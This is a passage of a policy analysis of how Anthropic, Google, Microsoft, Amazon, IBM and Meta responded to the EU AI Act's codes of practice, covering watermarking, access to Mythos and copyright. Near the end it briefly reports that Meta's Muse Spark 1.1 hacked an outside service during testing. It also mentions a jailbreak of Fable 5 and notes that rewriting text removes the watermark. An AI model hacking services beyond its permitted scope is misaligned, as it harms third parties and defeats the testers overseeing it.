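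EU law has changed Anthropic's products most visibly through Article 50 of the Act, which covers AI-generated content and is separate from the rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic signed the labelling code in July 2026, and in August it announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company is doing this to comply with the AI Act.

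The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". Normally the choice depends on a random number, but with watermarking it depends on a secret key combined with the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage fits the pattern and estimate the probability that Claude was involved. The watermark contains no information about the user.

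Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, based on an idea the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Anthropic could have adopted it earlier, so the law probably determined the timing. Companies may have other motives. Amy Worley, a data protection consultant, told Axios (*Europe's AI Act gets real*) that watermarks can help a company defend itself in court.

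Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, not just in Europe, because it has no "durable way to scope it by region", though it is still looking for alternatives.

The watermark cannot be detected reliably in short passages, which contain too few choices, and a complete rewrite removes it. Code and factual statements carry less of it because they often allow only one correct answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), text that Claude has only translated or proofread may also trigger detection. A positive result therefore does not show that Claude wrote the original.

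Generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks on models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how random the wording is. So far, only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some business customers, can use the text detector, but anyone can check the separate label that Claude attaches to image files.

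### Mythos, Fable and access from Europe

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to vetted organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. According to The Next Web, about 40 US companies and some government bodies had access, and UK financial institutions joined later, but EU institutions were still waiting for access.

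Anthropic chose these limits before the US government imposed any. They fit the Code, which lists access for vetted users among its examples of safety measures. A legal commentary on Mondaq presents Mythos as an example of the approach the Code recommends. But Anthropic said it wanted to prevent misuse and give defenders time, so it might well have done the same without the Code.

The Commission wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but four or five meetings with the company produced no agreement. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once the AI Office gained its enforcement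 powers in August. At the end of May, officials planned a trip to San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered ENISA access at about the same time, but the two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access.

By June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the general public. Fable had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It argued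 that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government relaxed the controls on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Europeans and Americans had both lost access to Fable for just over two weeks. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos a few days before Fable returned, but ENISA had not received it. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

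Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about this on 14 July. They had asked for its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as concluding that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". Greenberg said Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that Anthropic welcomed cooperation with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. He also said Anthropic was working with the US government on a more predictable arrangement for customers and governments abroad.

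ENISA obtained Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test Mythos 5, did not receive 5.1 either, so the limit was not specific to the EU.

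The reports attribute the delay to the negotiations and the US restrictions, not to the AI Act. EU law may have helped ENISA, because the AI Office's powers to demand access to models took effect five weeks before the Commission confirmed the agreement. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and there is no public sign that the Commission used those powers to get access to Mythos.

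### Does Anthropic gain when rivals must follow?

Anthropic had been developing its safety policy, the RSP, since 2023, so rules that made its rivals do the same would burden them more than Anthropic. It also helps define good practice, since it describes the RSP as "a model for industry-wide safety standards". Supporting regulation benefits its reputation too. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observes that Anthropic has used calls to regulate its own business to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight.

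Anthropic's cost advantage over its main American rivals is probably small, because the Future of Life Institute's comparison also lists safety frameworks for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which would have more to do if they offered models with systemic risk in the EU.

Anthropic did not address this objection in its July 2025 statement. It came closest that December, when it published its compliance framework and praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility and for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens". The EU rules also give small firms some relief. The safety chapter does not apply to most of them, and those it covers may file less detailed reports. That largely answers the worry about start-ups, but it does not help a large newcomer that has to build a safety department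 from nothing.

Anthropic has also asked for rules that could hurt its own business, including a government power to block dangerous releases. When the US government blocked its models in June, Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. It said such a power should be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Act comes closer to that standard than the June order did, because it sets out the Commission's powers and the company's rights of defence. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer the EU's approach even if it gives it no advantage over competitors.

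## Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM: signing with and without objections

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all signed the whole Code in time for the first official list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Google criticised the Code in the same post that announced its signature. Microsoft's president had said only that the company would probably sign, and Amazon and IBM have said little. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same changes while the Code was in draft, sometimes in the same words.

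Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all develop models and sell cloud services and software to other businesses. Some also resell rivals' models. For example, Microsoft's cloud offers OpenAI's models and Amazon's offers Anthropic's.

### Google's criticism of the drafts

Google took its complaints about the Code to national governments as well as to Brussels. An entry in Germany's public lobbying register, Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers totaling 130 pages that the company sent to federal ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025.

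Google's bluntest paper is a two-page response to the second draft of the code, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which went to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. Google warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and said the drafters were reviving ideas that lawmakers had rejected while negotiating the Act. It wanted the copyright rules to require only "reasonable efforts" to respect opt-outs and check acquired datasets, and to have no effect outside the EU. It said compulsory external risk assessments would create "bottlenecks" and might expose intellectual property. It also objected to disclosing exact parameter counts and the energy use of its training infrastructure, and offered size bands instead.

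Google argued to a German ministry that the Code would burden carmakers, chemical companies, drug makers and banks that fine-tune models. This worry proved mostly unfounded, because the Commission's later guidelines exempt all but the heaviest fine-tuning.

Eight days later Google sent the digital ministry a longer paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, on behalf of several model providers that it did not name. The providers called it a "red line" to give outside evaluators a view of a model's internal workings, or access to it without the usual restrictions. They wanted evaluators to work only through a programming interface, as customers do, and the provider to decide whether to publish the results. The security argument for restricting access is reasonable, because wider access to a model's weights makes theft easier. It doesn't justify letting the provider withhold results,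 which can be published without exposing the weights.

### Google's signature and its three objections

Google had not decided whether to sign when Agence Europe asked the day after the Code came out. On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties began, it announced that it would sign. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that it did so without opting out of any measure.

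Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced Google's decision in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that Google hoped the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to good and secure AI tools. He said the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but that both the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. He also cited a forecast that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, though this figure does not show how much the Code would cost.

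Walker singled out departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets. He cited no clause for any of them, so readers have to search the final text for the provisions he probably meant.

EU copyright law allows anyone to mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the work "in an appropriate manner". The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, restates that rule and leaves its interpretation to the courts. This largely answers the providers' complaint in February that the AI Office would become a copyright regulator.

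The Code may ask for less on opt-outs than the law does. Beyond robots.txt, signatories have to honour only machine-readable signals that meet certain conditions. The law still lets rights holders opt out by any appropriate means, and a company that follows the Code can be liable for ignoring those opt-outs.

Some of the commitments go beyond copyright law. Signatories must install technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content, and must set up a procedure for complaints from rights holders. Copyright law forbids the infringement but requires neither measure. Both commitments are mild, however. The safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, the drafters dropped a measure against "memorisation", a model's retention of its training content.

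Google also failed to get a "reasonable efforts" standard for pirated material. According to William Fry's *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*, signatories now have to exclude websites that routinely infringe copyright. The duty covers only sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale, and the EU will publish links to the official lists. A firm duty backed by these lists is arguably easier to follow than a vague one.

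Google's best point is that the commitments on web crawling have no geographical limit, so a signatory promises to respect European opt-outs even when it collects data in the United States. But this reach comes from the Act. Under recital 106, a provider selling a model in the EU should follow the copyright duty wherever the training took place, so Google would have faced the same problem if it had refused to sign.

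Another clause matters more to Google than to most signatories. It encourages companies that run a search engine to ensure that a publisher's opt-out from AI training does not directly harm the indexing of its pages. Publishers that depend on Google for readers might well want a binding rule rather than encouragement.

A company must send the AI Office a report on a model before releasing it, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, but neither the Act nor the Code makes the company wait for official approval. When Walker referred to slower approvals, he probably meant the steps that a company has to complete itself.

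The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a company to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. Google already had a safety framework, so these deadlines alone should rarely delay a release.

Outside evaluation, which Google called a "bottleneck" in February, is more likely to cause delay. The final Code requires it unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. Companies can also reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. Google's objection therefore holds for models that are much more capable than their predecessors but has little force for routine updates. The drafters also intended some delay for the most capable models, because an assessment required before release is of little use if it can never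 postpone the release.

Most of the information that signatories must document stays out of public view. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, makes the duty to inform business customers subject to the protection of trade secrets. The transparency chapter, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office request only the items it strictly needs and requires officials to keep them confidential.

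Google has a stronger case against the safety chapter. A signatory must give the AI Office its whole framework, unredacted, including an estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Rivals would value that forecast. The chapter allows companies to give ranges or probabilities, which reduces the problem, and the officials who read the framework are bound to secrecy, so the remaining risk is that the forecast leaks.

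Google's February paper criticised the template for the public summary of training data. The Act itself requires that summary, so companies that refuse to sign the code of practice must publish one too.

Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and other companies, welcomed the final Code's protection of trade secrets and its reference to EU copyright law. Google objected on both subjects less than three weeks later.

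### Google and the labelling code

Google raised objections again in 2026, listing 15 problems in its response to the second draft of the labelling code. For instance, the draft required at least two layers of machine-readable marking, while the Act requires only that content be marked in a machine-readable format. Google also wanted to remove the duty to provide free detection tools, or at least make it voluntary. It warned that the code might become "an unattractive option for signatories".

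Google signed the transparency code on 24 July 2026. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) wrote for the company that it supported transparency but feared that more rules would work against Europe's aim of simplification. She also argued that clear information would be harder to find if overlapping labels flooded the internet. That concern is reasonable for visible labels but hardly applies to invisible watermarks.

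Google has a commercial interest in how companies mark content. It develops SynthID, the technology behind Claude's text watermark, and Massin named Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners in spreading it. In its comments on the draft, Google had asked the drafters to delete a duty to cooperate on a detection interface that would work across providers. Google may simply have preferred voluntary cooperation, but it would also benefit if SynthID became the common standard.

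### Microsoft's requests and signature

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to "read the documents". He said he wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Meta announced its refusal the same day. Kroet reported that Microsoft was on the first official list of signatories two weeks later.

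Smith's tone was consistent with Microsoft's earlier statements. In 2023 the company had called for governments to license the most capable models. Its entry in the German lobbying register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists sensible requirements for developers of foundation models among its aims for the AI Act. Microsoft also wanted responsibility divided sensibly among those developers, the companies that build products on their models, and users. This was softer than its position in 2022, when it wanted the burden to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks.

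Microsoft nonetheless lobbied hard on the details. The entry lists seven papers to German ministries, the first in December 2024 and the last in October 2025, almost three months after it signed. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, from February 2025, called for "substantial revisions". Like Google, Microsoft complained about trade secrets and about access for outside evaluators. It also opposed a rule that companies commit a set percentage of engineering hours to safety work, arguing that this could discourage them from automating that work.

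Microsoft was probably one of the unnamed providers behind the joint paper that Google sent on 25 February. Microsoft had sent the economy ministry its own complaint about technical documentation 15 days earlier, and the opening of that complaint appears almost word for word in the joint paper.

By April, Microsoft was more positive. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed "several improvements" but still asked for many changes to the safety rules. The table compares four of its requests with the final chapter.

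| Microsoft's request in April 2025 | The final safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional, and encourage it only if the model adds risk, the company lacks expertise and qualified assessors exist | Outside assessment is compulsory, with exemptions for similarly safe models and for companies that cannot find assessors |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the main list of risks | It remains one of the four specified risks |
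| Drop a detailed risk plan for each model, due four weeks after notification | The four-week deadline applies to the company's general framework |
| Drop the duty to report near misses | Companies report serious incidents, but have to consider near misses when they reassess risks |

Microsoft got the principle of outside assessment changed only at the edges, though the two exemptions resemble conditions it had proposed itself.

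Microsoft argued that the risk of manipulation depends mostly on the product around a model, such as a companion app, and is hard to measure in the model alone. Six weeks earlier, the joint paper had used almost the same sentence to oppose including "large-scale discrimination", while calling the draft's narrower wording on manipulation an improvement. The argument has some merit, and OpenAI still has no risk tiers for manipulation. But a developer can test how persuasive its model is before anyone builds a product on it.

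A year after Microsoft signed, Brad Smith criticized Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). Nolan's article appeared nine days after the US government relaxed the controls that had led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. The EU's rules are long, and Microsoft wanted them shorter, but companies can read them in advance.

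### Amazon and IBM

The public record on Amazon and IBM is much thinner. As full signatories, both have accepted all three chapters, including the one on safety.

Amazon belongs to CCIA Europe, an association of mainly American technology companies that also includes Google and Meta. According to Agence Europe, the association complained in July 2025 that the final Code was still disproportionate. This is weak evidence of Amazon's own view, because the association's members disagreed about the Code, which Google and Amazon signed and Meta did not.

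### What business customers want from a supplier

A business that builds on someone else's model needs documentation of that model. For example, the Act treats scoring loan applicants as a high-risk use. From December 2027, a bank that uses a model for this, or its software supplier, will have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and to do so it must know the model's capabilities and limits. Article 53 already entitles companies that build on a model to this information, whether or not the model's provider signed the Code.

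Customers and suppliers do not always want the same documents. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to drop a list of the high-risk uses a model was allowed for, because such a list might confuse companies building on the model. A customer such as a bank would probably find the list helpful, at least as a warning, but a supplier has a reason to avoid writing one, since it might limit sales or look like a guarantee.

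Business customers also want confidentiality, which can conflict with safety monitoring. The joint paper said that model developers often cannot see business customers' data directly, so they could not do the logging described in the draft. It suggested giving customers tools to scan for misuse themselves. Microsoft similarly warned that monitoring could conflict with the requirements of "highly regulated global customers". In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI had cited its ability to monitor customers' use as a reason to spare it from strict rules. A bank may well prefer a supplier that cannot read its prompts, but that supplier will find it harder to notice when someone misuses the model.

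Customers also need to know that a model will stay available. The European Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, which would be expensive for anyone who had built a product on it. Companies that refuse to sign can expect closer scrutiny, and the Commission says signing brings "legal certainty and trust". A supplier can therefore present its signature as evidence that its models are less likely to run into trouble with the regulator.

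This is a useful sales argument for companies that sell to banks, hospitals and public authorities, whose purchasing departments already ask about compliance. It probably mattered more to these four than to a company like Meta, which makes its money from consumers and advertising, although Google does that too. It is unclear how many customers choose a supplier on this basis.

A careful buyer would also notice how little a signature covers:

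- It applies to the models for which the signatory is the provider. When Microsoft or Amazon resells another company's model, the relevant signature is that of the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta, whose Llama models both clouds have offered, has not.
- It concerns models, so it does not make an application built on one lawful. The bank remains responsible for its own duties.
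- It is not a certificate. According to the safety chapter, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance even for the provider.

Since enforcement began in August 2026, the four companies have published few details that customers can check. Axios reported that month that Microsoft's compliance involved changes to its internal governance and risk management. Those changes may be substantial, but customers cannot verify them.

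## Meta and xAI: refusing all or part of the Code

Google published its objections to the Code but signed it. Meta objected in broader terms and refused to sign any of it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter and declined the other two. The AI Act's duties and fines apply to both Meta and xAI regardless of what they signed.

### Kaplan's statement

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his opening line, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and his two reasons, that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

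ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports more of Kaplan's post. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. He said the overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on it. He did not cite any clause of the Code, so a fair test of his claims has to start with the provisions that would best support them.

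### Does the Code create legal uncertainty?

The best evidence for the first claim is in the Copyright chapter. Signatories must honour robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs that rights holders use widely, but the chapter sets no threshold for "widely". A company that crawls the web this year cannot be sure which opt-outs the AI Office will later think it should have honoured, and it cannot easily remove a work from a model it has already trained.

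The Code's legal standing is another weak point. The Safety and Security chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could keep every commitment and still lose a case. Meta could reasonably question the benefit of signing.

In the text that accompanied the Code in July 2025, the European Commission had already promised signatories "more legal certainty" than companies that prove compliance by other methods. The comparison holds up because a company that refuses to sign has mainly the Act's own wording to go by, which is vaguer than the Code's. The Act does not specify how providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, 2025).

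Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta, which did not sign the Code, has to guess how long a delay the AI Office would consider undue. Its copyright problem is also worse, because EU law lets rights holders opt out by any appropriate means, including those that few of them use.

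Meta's claim is right in one sense: a signatory makes promises on top of its legal duties, and the Commission has said it will judge signatories by whether they keep them. A signatory that wanted to meet the Act in its own way would also have to justify departing from its commitments. Rights holders might also try to use those commitments against it in court. This is a real drawback, particularly for a company that expects to argue with regulators about what the Act means, but it comes from making more promises rather than from unclear law.

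### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan's second claim is stronger, and outside evaluation is the best example. Article 55 requires providers to test their most capable models but does not require outside testers, and a recital mentions independent testing only as an option. The Code makes independent testing compulsory in most cases. A company that tests its models well internally could therefore satisfy Article 55 as written and still break the Code.

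The Code also requires a six-month forecast of the company's development plans, and the company must assign four separate responsibilities for risk to named people or bodies. Article 55 does not mention either requirement. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, and the Code adds a complaints procedure for rights holders.

Article 56 of the Act required some of this. The drafters had to cover the procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks and for documenting that work, so the Code had to do more than repeat Article 55. Kaplan's word "far" is hard to justify for measures like outside testing and forecasts, because both are ways of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is what Article 55 is about.

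The European Commission's other answer is that the Code is voluntary and not the only adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under the Act, a company that thinks requiring outside testing goes beyond the law can decline to sign, as Meta did, then test its models itself and defend that choice.

This answers the legal complaint better than the practical one. Meta does not have to adopt outside testing, but in the gap analysis the Commission suggests for non-signatories, it would have to explain why it doesn't need such testing. Even companies that rejected the Code would therefore be measured against it, and Meta has reason to object if it thinks the Code requires more than the law does.

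Others thought the Code asked for too little. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act accused the drafters of heavily watering down the tests for systemic risks. They said the third draft was at odds with the Act and could allow serious harm to elections and the European economy. Major copyright holders complained that the same draft "sets the bar so low" that it would not help them enforce their rights. The drafters revised the text again before July, so these criticisms may not apply to the final Code. Both sides could have been right, since the drafters added procedures that the Act does not spell out, while the former negotiators worried that companies might be able to leave some harms out of their tests.

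### An older dispute over European rules

Meta complained about unpredictable European rules a year before the Code existed. In 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an open letter with 48 other executives, academics and technologists. Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* quotes the letter's claim that Europe had become "less competitive and less innovative" than other regions and risked falling further behind because of "inconsistent regulatory decision making". Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, made much the same argument in a joint statement that summer.

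The letter did not explain which decisions were inconsistent. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* found hints that the letter was mainly about enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, told GZERO that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Meta had a particular interest in GDPR enforcement because privacy law limits how it can train on the billions of posts on its platforms.

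Privacy law also explains Meta's best-known decision to withhold a product. In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but not in the EU. A multimodal model handles images, video and sound as well as text. TechInformed quotes a spokesperson who blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The AI Act was due to enter into force the following month, but *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the decision to privacy rules. EU data regulators had said that Meta might be breaking those rules by training models on its users' data.

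Meta's choices support that explanation. It kept Llama 3.1, which processes only text, available in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to text models, so concern about the Act would not explain well why Meta withheld only its multimodal models.

Similarly, Meta began offering its chatbot, Meta AI, in the EU in March 2025, after a long standoff with privacy authorities. McKay reports in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that Europeans got a text chat in six languages, with fewer features than Americans had, and that Meta had not trained it on EU users' data.

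Meta did not delay the EU release of its first new model after refusing to sign the Code. It launched the model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the same date for placing it on the EU market. If the Act had made Europe as difficult as Kaplan suggested, Meta would have had an obvious reason to delay the release there.

Some Muse products still reach Europe in stages. In November 2026, Meta extended its Muse agent, an assistant that can shop, book travel and send emails, from the US to the UK. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Meta first discussed the launch with the UK's data protection and competition authorities, changed its terms, and agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act played no part in those talks.

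### From Llama to Muse

When Kaplan refused to sign, Meta was the best-known American supporter of open-weight models. The Act's open-source exemption, which spares developers some duties, would not have helped Meta much. It requires a licence open to anyone, and Llama's licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Kaplan did not mention the exemption as a reason for refusing.

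Meta then changed course and did not release the weights of its flagship model, Muse Spark, so the open-source exemption could not apply to it. Llama 4, released a year earlier in April 2025, was widely considered a failure (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit on which the company had spent billions of dollars. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

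Meta has since returned to open weights for its less capable models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and agents, but not those of the more advanced Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

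How the exemption applies to these models depends on each one's licence and capabilities:

- Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, probably qualifies. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has also published the training data summary that exempt models still need, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin.
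- Muse Spark Open qualifies only if its licence is equally free and the model does not pose systemic risk, which depends mainly on its training compute.
- Muse Wonder cannot qualify, because Meta has not released its weights.

The exemption exists because a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions has already given the public much of what the documentation would contain. It does not cover models with systemic risk because publication does not make a dangerous model safer. Publication may even make it more dangerous, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that the exemption does not extend to frontier releases.

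Kitson's article presents Muse Spark Open as a way to take advantage of the exemption. I doubt this was a major motive, since the exemption only reduces some paperwork. Wang and Zuckerberg gave bigger reasons, above all competition with China. Wang said he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and that the centre of open-source AI should remain in the United States.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but Google and Amazon, which both signed all of it, are among the cloud providers offering Meta's Muse Spark Open.

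### What Meta has agreed to

Although it refused the Code, Meta signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content in late July 2026, a few days after Google. According to *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, Meta presented this as a continuation of its own work. It had begun labelling AI material on its platforms in February 2024 and had recently released a research tool for detecting images made with Meta AI. Like Google, it warned that too many labels could confuse people, and it asked the EU not to add unnecessary complexity.

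Like the code Meta refused, the labelling code is voluntary but rests on binding duties. A company that ignores those duties risks the same maximum fine, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Kaplan's argument about uncertainty would apply here too, since the labelling duties are new and no court has interpreted them. Meta signed anyway, probably because it was already doing most of what the code asked for.

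Meta has also hesitated over requests from the US government. In June 2026, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing the company to submit its models for voluntary federal review, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been working with the government on tests of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. Meta told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

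Meta's reply to Washington was much friendlier than Kaplan's post, but in both cases the company stayed out of an arrangement that its main American competitors had joined. This weakens the idea that Meta simply dislikes European regulation.

Meta did join other developers in September 2026, when Zuckerberg and the leaders of five other companies signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a follow-up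 meeting in December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

These promises resemble the governance rules in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta accepted outside checks and board oversight in Washington a year after it refused the Code, which required similar measures. The American text is much shorter and vaguer, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

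| Voluntary commitment | Meta's response | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| The Code, July 2025 | Refused | AI Act fines |
| US federal model reviews, June 2026 | Had not agreed, but hoped to soon | No legal duty |
| Labelling code, July 2026 | Signed | AI Act fines |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | A moral obligation |
| UK monitoring scheme for the Muse agent, November 2026 | Agreed | UK data protection law |

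How much a government gets to see may explain this pattern better than fear of fines. The Code requires a detailed report to the AI Office before a model's release, and the US reviews would give officials the model itself. By contrast, the labelling code covers a model's output, and under the White House accord the companies hire their own auditors. Fear of fines doesn't explain why Meta signed a code backed by fines but held back from federal reviews that carried none. The explanation based on government access is only a plausible guess, because there are only five cases and Meta said it intended to accept the US reviews.

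### How Meta complies without the Code

The AI Office decides, mostly in private, whether Meta's "alternative adequate means" of compliance are good enough. Meta does not have to publish a comparison of its measures with the Code's.

Meta's clearest public step is the training data summary for Muse Spark, which it had to publish whether or not it signed the Code. Meta answered "No" to the form's question about whether it had signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs, and then had to describe its own measures. It wrote that it provides information about its web crawlers on a developer page, which it may update from time to time. Elsewhere in the form, it wrote that its crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols".

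This answer gives little detail on the question the Copyright chapter was meant to settle. Publishers cannot tell from it which opt-out signals Meta honours, other than presumably robots.txt. Meta may have given the AI Office a fuller account in its copyright policy, which Meta does not have to publish.

Meta has its own safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute included in its comparison of company policies. The legal duties in Article 55 apply to any Muse model that poses systemic risk, and Muse Spark probably does, given its place near the top of the rankings. The Next Web reports that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, one of several incidents involving the same testing supplier. If that was a serious incident under the Act, Meta had to report it like any other provider, but without the Code's deadlines.

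It is unclear how much extra scrutiny Meta will get for staying outside the Code. In July 2026 an official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, even though OpenAI signed the full Code.

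### xAI's partial signature

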